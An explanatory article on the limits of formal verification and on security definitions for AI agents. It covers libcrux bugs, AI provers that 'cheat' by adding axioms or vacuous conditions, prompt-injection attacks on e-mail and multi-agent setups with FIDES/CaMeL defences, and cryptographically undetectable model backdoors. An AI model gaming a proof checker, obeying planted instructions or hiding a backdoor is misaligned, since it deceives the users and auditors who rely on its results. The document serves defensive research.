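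The result is still important despite these exclusions. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The WPA2 proof missed the KRACK attack because it lacked that connection and stopped before the devices installed their keys. DeepMind's researchers also listed most of these exclusions themselves, so a careful reader can work out what the proofs cover.

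### libcrux: bugs on both sides of the boundary

Readers had a harder time with libcrux's proofs. The company Cryspen, which Kobeissi's paper calls CE Labs, develops libcrux, a library of the basic cryptographic functions that protocols like Signal's rely on. Cryspen wrote much of the newer code in Rust and verified many of the core modules with hax, a tool that translates Rust into F\*, another language for machine-checked proofs.

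Nine of Kobeissi's thirteen vulnerabilities were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Computers can store the bytes of a number in either of two orders, so the same two bytes may mean 258 on one machine and 513 on another. libcrux has separate versions of some functions for different processors, and these versions used different byte orders. As a result, two phones can derive different keys from the same data, and the recipient can't decrypt the message.

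A security theorem about the protocol, even one as detailed as DeepMind's, would not have exposed this bug, because such theorems assume that the faulty function is correct. The bug broke completeness rather than soundness, since messages that nobody could open were still secret. Users notice a break in completeness quickly.

Some of the other eight were more dangerous. In one, a counter could overflow and return to an earlier value, causing the software to encrypt two messages with the same nonce. KRACK exploited the same kind of nonce reuse in WPA2. In another, the library omitted a mandatory check on X25519, a common method for agreeing on a key. Such checks reject public keys chosen to force the shared secret to a value the attacker knows, as in the Bluetooth attack.

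The remaining four were inside the boundary, in specifications and proofs. The simplest concerns ML-KEM, the US standard for post-quantum key exchange. To save space, ML-KEM stores numbers between 0 and 3328 in a compressed form with only d bits. To decompress a stored value y, the software has to find the whole number nearest to 3329 × y / 2ᵈ. Programs usually do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then rounding down:

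⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

With d = 10 and y = 3, the exact quotient is about 9.75. The formula adds 512 before dividing by 1,024 and correctly gives 10. A specification without the 512 would give 9. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, reports that libcrux's specification had the wrong constant in this formula.

Proof software can't detect a wrong constant in the specification, because the specification is its only source for what decompression should do. A proof that a program meets the specification will go through if the program has the same wrong constant, and should fail if the program has the right one. libcrux's developers run standard test cases, which a decompression function with a badly wrong constant would almost certainly fail. So the running code was probably correct, and nobody had completed a proof that tied it to that line of the specification.

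If so, calling this bug a "vulnerability" overstates it, since a wrong constant in a specification doesn't let anyone read a message. It is still a serious defect in the evidence, because a buyer who read that the ML-KEM code was verified would have assumed that someone had checked it against the standard, when they had checked it against an incorrect specification.

One of the others did more damage to the proofs. To speed up ML-DSA, the corresponding standard for signatures, libcrux uses AVX2, special instructions on Intel processors that handle several numbers at once. The proofs took the behavior of these instructions as an axiom, a statement that the proof software accepts without proof. The specification of multiplication was wrong, which made the AVX2 proofs unsound. A proof that uses a false axiom can reach a false conclusion even if every step is valid, so someone has to correct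 the axiom and check the proofs again.

### The developers' reply

In February 2026, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen answered the early criticism in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. Users also have to trust the unverified code, the system libraries, the Rust compiler, hax and F\*. He added that each part of the library has documentation of what its proofs cover, and that a library can use formal verification and still have bugs.

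His best evidence comes from an older project, HACL\*, whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code and added 1,800 lines of unverified C to connect it to different systems. In nine years, they found errors in the specifications twice. Users found bugs in the unverified C more often. If most of the bugs are in about 1% of the code, reviewers know where to look, so verification is useful even when the library as a whole has bugs.

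Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one that verification should have caught. In response, Symbolic Software examined the library and reported three bugs, including the one in the rounding constant. The later version of Kobeissi's paper lists four.

Kobeissi has a commercial interest here, since his company sells security audits, but most of his criticism holds up despite this. Bhargavan's account of the guarantees is precise, but he published it after the bugs appeared. He began it by saying that he had learned to resist simplifying for a larger audience, and that Cryspen had started revising its documentation that week. Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. The two projects differed in how systematically they documented the boundary between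 verified and unverified code, whether they reran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered.

The boundary of what has been proved has caused confusion elsewhere. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify in Lean "all of the core RV-64 chips" (parts of the proof system, not hardware) of SP1 Hypercube, a system similar to OpenVM. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs established strong properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

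### A developer who wants to pass

The errors so far have been unintentional. In a second paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) considers a developer who wants insecure code to look verified. This is the auditor's game with a proof pipeline in place of an AI model.

The translation is the weak point. hax rewrites Rust code in 35 phases before F\* checks it, and the proof applies to the rewritten code. Kobeissi looked for places where the translated program behaves differently from the original, where it relies on operations with unspecified results, or where a developer can insert a fact without proving it. He then wrote five examples of insecure cryptographic code that compile, pass their functional tests and go through the translation without a warning.

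In these cases, the proof software correctly checks the version it receives, so the fault lies elsewhere. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar chain in which one set of tools translates Rust into Lean, separate libraries supply the specifications, and AI systems find the proofs. Lean checks the proofs, but it can't check whether the translation was faithful.

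DeepMind's approach avoids this problem by starting from the machine code. Signal Shot instead aims to verify Signal's Rust source in Lean. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind Lean, runs the project with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Signal Shot's proofs rest on assumptions about a translator and a compiler, while DeepMind's rest on a model of the processor. If both efforts cover the same functions, a mistake in one set of assumptions would be unlikely to appear in the other.

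### How AI provers cheat

An AI prover's task, like a developer's, is to get the checker to accept, and sometimes the easiest way is to change what the checker checks. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that leading models do well at proving programs correct, for a few dollars per line of Rust, but still try to "cheat".

Inventing an axiom is the crudest method. Suppose an agent must prove that a function always returns the correct product of two numbers, but can't. It can declare that claim as an axiom, and the theorem then follows in one line. Lean will accept the proof because every step is valid given the axiom.

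Checking that the specification is unchanged would not expose the trick, because the theorem keeps the exact wording that people approved while its proof depends on an assumption added without their approval.

This form of cheating is easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on and a script can compare that list with the few axioms agreed to be allowed. Cheating is harder to catch when the agent is supposed to write part of the specification. The agent might prove the theorem only for inputs that satisfy some condition, and choose a condition that no input satisfies. The theorem is then vacuously true, and its proof passes the axiom check.

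*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that Lean's acceptance doesn't show that an agent preserved the intended statement, or even submitted the same file that people later reviewed. To address this, it runs the agent in an isolated environment, then checks the axioms separately and, for some tasks, uses an independent program to compare the result with the original statement.

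*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) goes further and treats every agent, solver and translation as untrusted by default. Agents can't edit the specifications, and every accepted result needs a certificate that a program can check. According to the paper, users must still trust the kernels, the compilers, a few parsers and the specifications. It describes the protection around the specifications as ordinary code and the weaker part of the system. An agent that can't get Lean to accept a false proof may still be able to manipulate the script that decides which file Lean reads.

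### What to check before relying on a proof

With a machine-checked proof, users don't have to trust that DeepMind's agents were clever or careful, as they would if a model reported no bugs. Someone still has to check that the specification covers what users need and that the code they run is inside the verification boundary, but both are much easier to inspect than an auditor's competence.

1. **The theorem.** Which property does it state, and against which attacker? A proof that a program never reads outside its own memory is useful, but a program with that property can still send every message unencrypted.
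2. **The specification.** Who reviewed it, and does it reject programs that are known to be broken? If the specification can be run, someone should run it on the official test cases. This would probably have exposed libcrux's rounding constant.
3. **The model of the cryptography.** A symbolic theorem assumes that the ciphers are perfect. A computational one should say which problems must be hard, and whether the attacker may have a quantum computer.
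4. **The axioms.** Every axiom should be either a standard part of the proof system or an assumption that the developers have stated and defended.
5. **The boundary.** Which functions are inside it, in which version, for which processor? Code that generates keys, counts messages or connects modules deserves particular attention, since so many of the failures have been there.
6. **The path to the running program.** If the proof is about source code or a translation of it, the compiler and the translator have to be correct too.
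7. **Changes.** A proof covers the code as it was. Cryspen requires every change to libcrux to pass the proofs again before the developers accept it, which is good practice, but it protects only the verified modules.
8. **The conditions of use.** Someone who has linked a laptop to their Signal account is already outside DeepMind's machine-code theorems, which allow each person one device.

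## A security game for language-model agents

The theorems about Signal start from a precise statement of what an attacker must not achieve. An AI agent that reads and acts on someone's e-mail usually has no such statement, even though anyone can send it text. In March 2026, Villa and colleagues proposed a general form for these statements. They describe AI systems as algorithms, as cryptographers describe encryption schemes, and define a security game in which an attacker tries to make the system misbehave.

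### Learning, inference and acceptable results

The framework calls any classifier, chatbot or agent an AIOracle. An AIOracle works in two phases. In the first, an algorithm called LEARN turns data into a model. LEARN runs in several rounds because developers usually train a language model on a huge collection of text and then refine it on smaller sets of examples. Before each round, another algorithm draws that round's data from the "source", which stands for all existing data.

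In the second phase, an algorithm called INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The prompt is the user's request, and the context is whatever else the application supplies, such as the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and tool output. For an agent, the result is a program. If a user asks for a summary of unread e-mail, INFER returns code that fetches the messages, calls INFER again to summarise them and shows the user the summary. The second call puts text written by strangers into the model's input.

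The game also needs a predicate, φ, which takes a prompt, a context and a result and is true if the result is acceptable. Villa and colleagues want φ to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. In their example, a user asks "what is my next meeting?" and is told that it is the one after the current meeting. The answer is correct but useless, so φ should be false. The framework doesn't specify which results are acceptable, so two companies or governments could define φ differently.

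An AIOracle is p-complete if its result satisfies φ with probability at least p when no attacker interferes.

### The game, line by line

Four flags specify what the attacker can do.

- `see_model`: inspect the model after a given round of training, as anyone can with downloadable weights.
- `inject_learn`: replace the training data in a given round.
- `inject_infer`: choose the context, for example by planting text in a web page that the agent will read.
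- `black_box`: send the finished model any prompts and contexts and read the results.

With the flags set, the game runs as follows.

1. The model starts out empty, and so do the attacker's notes.
2. In each round of training, the game draws that round's data from the source.
3. If `see_model` is on for the previous round, the attacker sees the model as it stands. Otherwise the attacker sees nothing.
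4. The attacker proposes replacement data and updates its notes.
5. If `inject_learn` is off for this round, the game discards the replacement and keeps the original data.
6. LEARN updates the model, and the next round begins.
7. After the last round, the attacker sees the finished model if `see_model` is on for that round.
8. If `black_box` is on, the attacker can query the finished model.
9. The attacker submits a prompt and a context.
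10. If `inject_infer` is off, the game replaces the context with an empty one.
11. INFER computes the result.
12. If φ accepts the result, the attacker loses.
13. If a second predicate, ψ, classes the attack as trivial, the attacker also loses.
14. Otherwise the attacker wins.

The attacker always chooses the prompt, even when the attacker represents a stranger who can only send the user e-mail. This gives the attacker more power than the stranger would have, but φ depends on the prompt, so an agent does not lose by carrying out a legitimate request in it.

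The attacker's advantage is its win rate minus the system's ordinary failure rate:

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

Suppose an assistant gives acceptable results 98% of the time without an attack, so p = 0.98, and an attacker can get an unacceptable result 40% of the time. The attacker's advantage is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. Subtracting 0.02 excludes failures that would have happened anyway, which is also the purpose of subtracting one half in the encryption game. A system is ε-secure for a given set of flags if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

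A buyer needs to know both p and the advantage, because the advantage alone can mislead. If an assistant fails 30% of the time without an attacker and 40% with one, the advantage is only 0.10, but users still face a 40% failure rate under attack.

Measuring p is also harder than it looks in the example. The formal definition requires acceptable results with probability p for every efficient algorithm that picks the prompt and context without seeing the model. An attacker whose only flag is `inject_infer` has the same powers as such an algorithm, so its advantage can never exceed zero. Its successes count as ordinary failures and lower p. If a developer measured the 98% on typical customer requests, it is not the p of the definition. The sensible repair is to define p on a fixed set of ordinary requests.

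"Efficient" also needs a different definition, because cryptographers define it relative to key length, and a trained model has no key. A usable claim would limit the attacker to, say, a million queries and $100,000 of computing.

### Excluding trivial wins

The rule in step 13 is there because an attacker who controls the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask it whether they can. The model would have learned what it was taught, so Villa and colleagues don't count this as a break.

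Cryptographers have a similar rule that lets attackers request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one they have to break, and a program can enforce it by comparing two strings. The corresponding rule for poisoned training data is much harder to write. In another example from the paper, an attacker plants bomb-making instructions in web pages about a Swiss dish, so that a harmless request for the recipe later produces them. That should count as a real attack, but it has the same structure as the elephant example, because in both cases the attacker changed the data and the model repeated the changes. Villa and colleagues say that ψ should depend on the original data, the changed data and the final exchange, but they don't define it. The game no longer covers poisoning if ψ excludes every win that follows from the changed data, but if ψ excludes too little, no system that learns from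 its data can be secure.

When the attacker can't touch the training data, ψ never applies and the game is complete except for φ.

### Pairing a generator with a filter

The main theorem concerns a common design in which one model, the generator, proposes a result and another, the filter, decides whether to release it. Villa and colleagues call them the "creative" and the "boring" AIOracle. The generator is responsible for one criterion, such as helpfulness, and the filter for another, such as harmlessness. If the filter rejects a result, the system returns nothing. Under the theorem, if each part is complete and secure for its own criterion, the pair is complete and secure for both together.

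The proof is a reduction. Anyone who can attack the pair can also attack the generator alone by simulating the filter, or the filter alone by simulating the generator. The pair fails only when at least one part fails, so its failure rate is at most the sum of the parts' failure rates. Suppose each part fails 2% of the time without an attacker, and an attacker can raise either part's failure rate by at most 5 percentage points. The pair then fails at most 4% of the time without an attacker and at most 14% of the time under attack.

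The theorem doesn't guarantee that a system with a filter is safer than its generator alone. The filter and the generator each determine whether the system meets a different criterion, so neither can make up for the other's mistakes.

The proof sketch also seems to miss a case. Suppose the generator produces a useful but harmful answer and the filter correctly rejects it. Neither part has failed, but the user gets an empty answer, which is not helpful. The theorem therefore needs to assume that an empty answer is acceptable whenever the filter correctly rejects. This is reasonable if φ requires only safety, since an agent that does nothing cannot leak information, but not if φ also requires helpfulness.

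The largest assumption is that a secure filter exists. A cryptographic reduction would instead assume that something like AES is secure. No filter for harmful text has a comparable record of surviving attacks, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that a filter much simpler than the generator can work at all.

### What an auditor could measure

Because φ is "not implementable", as Villa and colleagues put it, nobody can run step 12 as written. An auditor has to replace φ, usually with a panel of people or another AI model.

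If the judge makes random mistakes, the damage is limited. In the earlier example, if it misjudged 5% of acceptable results and 5% of unacceptable ones, the measured ordinary failure rate would be 6.8% instead of 2%, and the attacker's measured win rate would be 41% instead of 40%. The measured advantage would be about 0.34 instead of 0.38, and an auditor who knew the judge's error rate could correct for it. But an adaptive attacker will look for results that this particular judge gets wrong. The average error rate doesn't predict how often that succeeds, so the auditor can't use it to correct the measured advantage, which then describes security only as this judge scores it.

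The other approach is to choose a predicate that a program can check. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), the challenger generates a random marker and hides a request in a document that the agent reads, asking it to print the marker. The attacker wins if the marker appears in the agent's output. This check requires no judgment about what counts as obeying the request, and a long random string will almost never appear by chance.

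Simple checks can still give the wrong result. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives agents tasks such as paying bills and booking hotels, and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to book one hotel. An attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and AgentDojo counted the attack as a success because the second hotel's name appeared there.

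Some definitions compare two systems instead of applying a predicate to results. Sternak, Runje and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Prompt Leakage Attacks on Large Language Models Using Agentic Approach*, define this way whether a chatbot leaks its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The attacker talks either to the real chatbot or to a copy whose instructions have had the secrets removed, and tries to tell which it is. If it can't, the secrets haven't leaked in any form. But the definition requires the attacker's advantage over guessing to stay small however much effort it makes. With unlimited questions, an attacker can detect even a tiny difference in how the two chatbots phrase things, so the definition needs a limit on the number of questions. It also leaves the user to decide how small the advantage must be.

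A security definition based on comparison can also be too weak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with a reference system that performs the same task safely. Suppose the reference system tells people whether their guess at a secret is right, and an injected instruction makes the agent send out the secret itself. The basic definition allows this because it compares what people can learn from all possible inputs, and someone who tried every guess could learn the secret from the reference system too.

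### FIDES and CaMeL

Two agent designs make a useful predicate checkable by tracking where data come from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft that gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other who may read them. Data derived from several sources get the strictest combination of those sources' labels. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both.

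Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent e-mails about a project for a manager. One of the e-mails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

1. The planner, the model that decides which tools to use, asks for the e-mails. FIDES stores their text in a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second model, which has no access to tools, to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a new variable with the same labels.
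3. The planner asks to send the new variable to the manager.
4. Before anything leaves, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The policy can require that the decision to send came from trusted data, that every recipient may read the content, or both.

The malicious e-mail can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads it. If the planner does open the variable, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and the policy blocks any later action that requires trust. As a compromise, the planner can ask the second model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an e-mail requests a meeting. A malicious e-mail can then influence the plan by only one bit.

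The formal guarantee covers data that the agent copies from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions or from timing. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive to be practical.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the plan even earlier. One model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. A second model, which has no tools, processes that data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of every value and checks a policy before each tool call. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new branch.

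*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports gaps in the tracking done by CaMeL's interpreter. In a simplified version of one example, a program sets the variable "rich" to true and changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. It then e-mails an outsider if "rich" is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would have changed the variable, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, and the e-mail reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write the program directly, but the tracking wouldn't prevent the leak if the planner happened to write a similar one.

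To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that secret data can't affect a program's public outputs, though it might affect whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and it applies to the actual interpreter that calls the model. A programmer can relax the protection by explicitly declaring some untrusted data trustworthy, which is called endorsement.

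Secure agents may also become insecure when they work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The second agent fetched the data from a database in which an attacker had planted an instruction, and the first passed the summary to the third for sending. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it obeyed the planted instruction and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well. Each agent's guarantee still held, but it assumed that its user's request was trustworthy. As with WPA2's two proofs, nobody had checked that one part supplied what the other assumed. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

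### The cost in usefulness

Villa and colleagues say it isn't clear how often FIDES halts. Benchmark results partly answer this. With GPT-4o and no protection, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on AgentDojo. FIDES with its policies stopped them all, but when there was no attack, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 99% to 53%, and the share of office tasks from 75% to 59%.

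Better planning recovers some of the loss. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) told the planner which policies applied so that it could avoid breaking them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the share of tasks completed without asking a person for approval rose from 50% under FIDES to 59%. The share was 24% for an unprotected agent that needs approval for every consequential action. Comparing against that agent seems fairer than the usual comparison, because companies often don't let unprotected agents act alone.

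CaMeL also hinders stronger models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced task completion on an industrial benchmark by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they ran CaMeL without data policies, which reduce task completion further. Garby and colleagues measured the policies' effect on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table gives their results with MiMo-v2.5, including results for Randori, an agent written in their own programming language. The last column counts only attacks that the agent's plan could have carried out.

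| Agent | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 34 of 48 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori | 31 of 48 | 141 of 141 |

Endorsement accounts for part of Randori's better result, but it also allows some attacks. Two succeeded with GPT-5.2. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when the user has told the agent to obey whatever the file contains.

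Policies also have to cover the right flows. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. These attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal policies and never against a stricter mode, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define outside a benchmark. Designs also differ in the amount of computation they need. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an unprotected agent uses, and a FIDES-style design added 29.6 times as many.

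The strongest models now resist most of these attacks without any such design. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested unprotected models on a benchmark of fixed attacks, and none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which some succeeded against each of the 13 leading models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A developer who wants a bound that holds against adaptive attackers still needs a check outside the model.

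### A full claim for an e-mail agent

Such a check makes it possible to state a complete security claim, in this case that an e-mail agent never sends inbox data to an address its user did not approve.

Suppose all outgoing mail passes through a small program called the gate, and the user keeps a list of approved addresses that the agent can't edit. Once the agent has read anything from the inbox, the gate blocks every message to an address not on the list.

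- Goal: the attacker wins if, after the agent has read from the inbox, the agent gets a message out to an address that was not on the list at that moment.
- Powers: the attacker can send the user any e-mails, knows the agent's code and the list, can inspect the model, and may even have trained it. It can't change the gate, the list or the user's requests, and it controls no approved mailbox.
- Resources: unlimited computation, and any number of e-mails and sessions.
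- Bound: the attacker's chance of winning is zero if the assumptions hold.

The goal is stricter than the original sentence, because a blocked message might have contained no inbox data. But a program can use the mail server's log to decide who has won, without judging what a message reveals. Unlike φ, which covers a single result, the predicate covers the whole log.

In Villa and colleagues' game, this attacker would have all four flags. The bound can still be zero because the gate doesn't rely on the model. An attacker who replaced the model with their own program would face the same gate. Garby and colleagues make a similar argument for plans without endorsement, where even a fully compromised model can do only what the trusted tools allow.

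The assumptions carry most of the weight.

1. The gate covers every way out. An agent that can also open web pages could put inbox text into a web address and request it from the attacker's site. Calendar invitations and error reports raise the same problem.
2. The restriction survives between sessions. If the agent keeps notes, the gate has to treat them as inbox data the next day.
3. Only the user changes the list, and understands each change. If the agent may ask for new addresses, an attacker can try to get it to ask. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see many approval requests start to accept them without thinking, and that attackers may manipulate what a request displays.
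4. Approved recipients don't pass the data on, for instance through automatic forwarding.
5. The gate, the mail software and the operating system work as specified. The gate could be small enough for a machine-checked proof, but the other two are not.

An auditor can work through this list, and one message in the log to an unapproved address would refute the claim.

The protection is also inconvenient because once the agent has read a stranger's question, it can't reply until the user approves the address. Labeling individual messages, as FIDES does, would let the agent send the stranger's own words back, but the claim would then depend on the labels being correct and would no longer cover what the agent's choices reveal.

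The claim does not cover other harms. A malicious e-mail could still make the agent send the manager a false summary, or send one colleague's salary to another whose address is approved. An agent that never sends anything would satisfy the claim, so a buyer should also ask for a completeness figure, such as the share of a hundred typical tasks that the agent finishes.

### The same attempt for biological weapons

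AI developers also want to be able to claim that a model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon. Some parts of this claim are easy to specify, such as the attacker's resources and access. The attacker might have a thousand accounts, six months and a million dollars, but no access to the model's weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the attacker can also inspect and retrain the model.

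The goal is much harder. "Meaningful help" implies a comparison with what the attacker could have done anyway, which suggests a definition much like an advantage:

help = Pr[success with the model] − Pr[success without it].

With or without the model, the attacker would have textbooks, the internet and other companies' models. A referee would have to see whether the weapon works, but nobody can let people try to build one. The answer also depends on who the attacker is, because the same explanation of a laboratory technique might help a beginner a great deal and a professional not at all. If a competitor releases a more helpful model, the attacker's chance of success without the first model rises, so the first model's measured help falls even though the model itself hasn't changed.

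Judging the model's answers instead of the outcome requires φ again, in its hardest form. Much of the knowledge that could help with a weapon also helps with vaccines and diagnosis, so a judge would have to know what the reader intends. Many individually harmless answers can also add up to help with a weapon. The game of Villa and colleagues checks only the last result. A predicate over the whole conversation would still miss what the attacker learned elsewhere.

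The bound is also unspecified. In the e-mail claim it came from the gate, and in encryption it comes from a hardness assumption. The nearest equivalent here would be the assumption that building such a weapon is too hard for anyone without expert help. That assumption concerns people, laboratories and suppliers at a particular time rather than a mathematical problem, and no reduction connects it to the model's answers. Any model that explains biology adds some risk, so somebody would have to decide how much is acceptable. For a catastrophe, the limit might be one in a million or less, which is too small for any experiment of practical size to detect. Even if 300 volunteers all failed at a harmless substitute task, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1%, by the same rule as for 300 failed attacks.

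A developer can make narrower claims that others can test, for example that beginners with the model did no better at a certain laboratory exercise than beginners without it, or that a filter blocked 99% of a fixed set of dangerous questions. To infer the original claim from either of these, the developer would need to argue that anyone who could use the model to build a weapon would also have done better at the exercise, or would have had to ask questions that the filter blocks.

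## Hidden backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

A precise definition can also be used to prove that some audits must fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this for audits that look for backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let whoever holds a secret key control a model's answers. The paper shows that a dishonest trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor so that an auditor could tell the altered model from an honest one only by breaking a standard cryptographic assumption.

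In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company could secretly charge customers to tell them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan. Applications altered this way almost never turn up in an ordinary sample, so the accuracy check doesn't expose the backdoor.

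### The detection game

A backdoor consists of two algorithms. One produces a trained model and a key. The other uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model's answer flips.

1. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to train a model with the honest algorithm or the backdoor algorithm.
2. The auditor examines the model. With query access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read the answers. With weight access, the auditor receives a complete description of the model, including every weight.
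3. The auditor guesses which algorithm the challenger used.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage over guessing. The auditor takes the attacker's usual role in a security game, as the player whose success the definition limits.

Suppose an efficient auditor passes honest models with probability c and models with an undetectable backdoor with probability s. If it played the game by guessing "honest" whenever it passes a model, its advantage would be (c − s)/2. Because the backdoor is undetectable, this advantage must be negligible, so c and s are practically equal. An auditor that passes 95% of honest models would also pass about 95% of the backdoored ones, which is too small a difference for the audit to be useful.

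Tests of robustness fail for the same reason. The honest algorithm might guarantee that small changes to an input never flip the answer, while in the backdoored model every input has a nearby input that gets a different answer. An efficient test that reliably told these models apart would win the game.

### A signature check inside the model

A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The trainer divides the numbers in each input into n groups and picks a secret pattern of n bits. The altered model checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n results match the pattern, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. An ordinary input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. But anyone who reads the weights or sees enough altered inputs can work out the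 pattern and use the backdoor too.

A digital signature prevents such copying. The trainer keeps a private signing key and builds the public signature check into the model. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the message specifies. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original would.

An auditor with query access can notice the change only by finding an input on which the two models differ. Any such input contains a valid signature, so an auditor who finds one has forged a signature. This reduction works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature, if secure signature schemes exist. Further training may not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

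The theorem doesn't cover auditors with weight access. The signature check is part of the network, and the construction isn't designed to hide it, so an auditor who reads the weights may recognise it. The auditor could then report the backdoor but couldn't trigger it or supply a working exploit, because the weights contain only the public key.

### Tampering with the random numbers

To defeat auditors who see the weights, the 2022 paper turns to a much simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random, leaves them alone, and trains only the weights that combine its outputs. The model's answer is the sign of

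w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)),

where x is the input, the g's and b's are random, and the w's come from training. This method is known as random Fourier features.

The dishonest trainer follows the honest training procedure except for drawing the g's from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector to x shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

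Even with all the weights and the training data, an auditor would have to tell the doctored random numbers from genuine ones. That problem is a variant of learning with errors, and solving it would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The paper also describes how to backdoor networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit, under a different assumption. Infineon's chips also drew their secrets from the wrong distribution, but a simple test could recognise their keys.

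However, this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker's change can subtract one version from the other to get the key.

### How far the results reach language models

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their results for classifiers and similar predictors. Their result for backdoors that stay undetectable even when the auditor can see the weights is hard to extend to language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution. A pre-trained language model has many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution its weights should follow if it was trained honestly.

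Researchers extended the result to language models in 2024, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes these constructions as "far from practical". The paper's own construction for deep networks withstands even detectors with unlimited computing power.

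Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They claim a different property, that a defender can't find an input that triggers the backdoor. An auditor might still be able to detect that the backdoor exists.

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has much less power. Kaneko proves that such an attacker can't cryptographically protect a backdoor if the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the examples' labels. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install it in the model.

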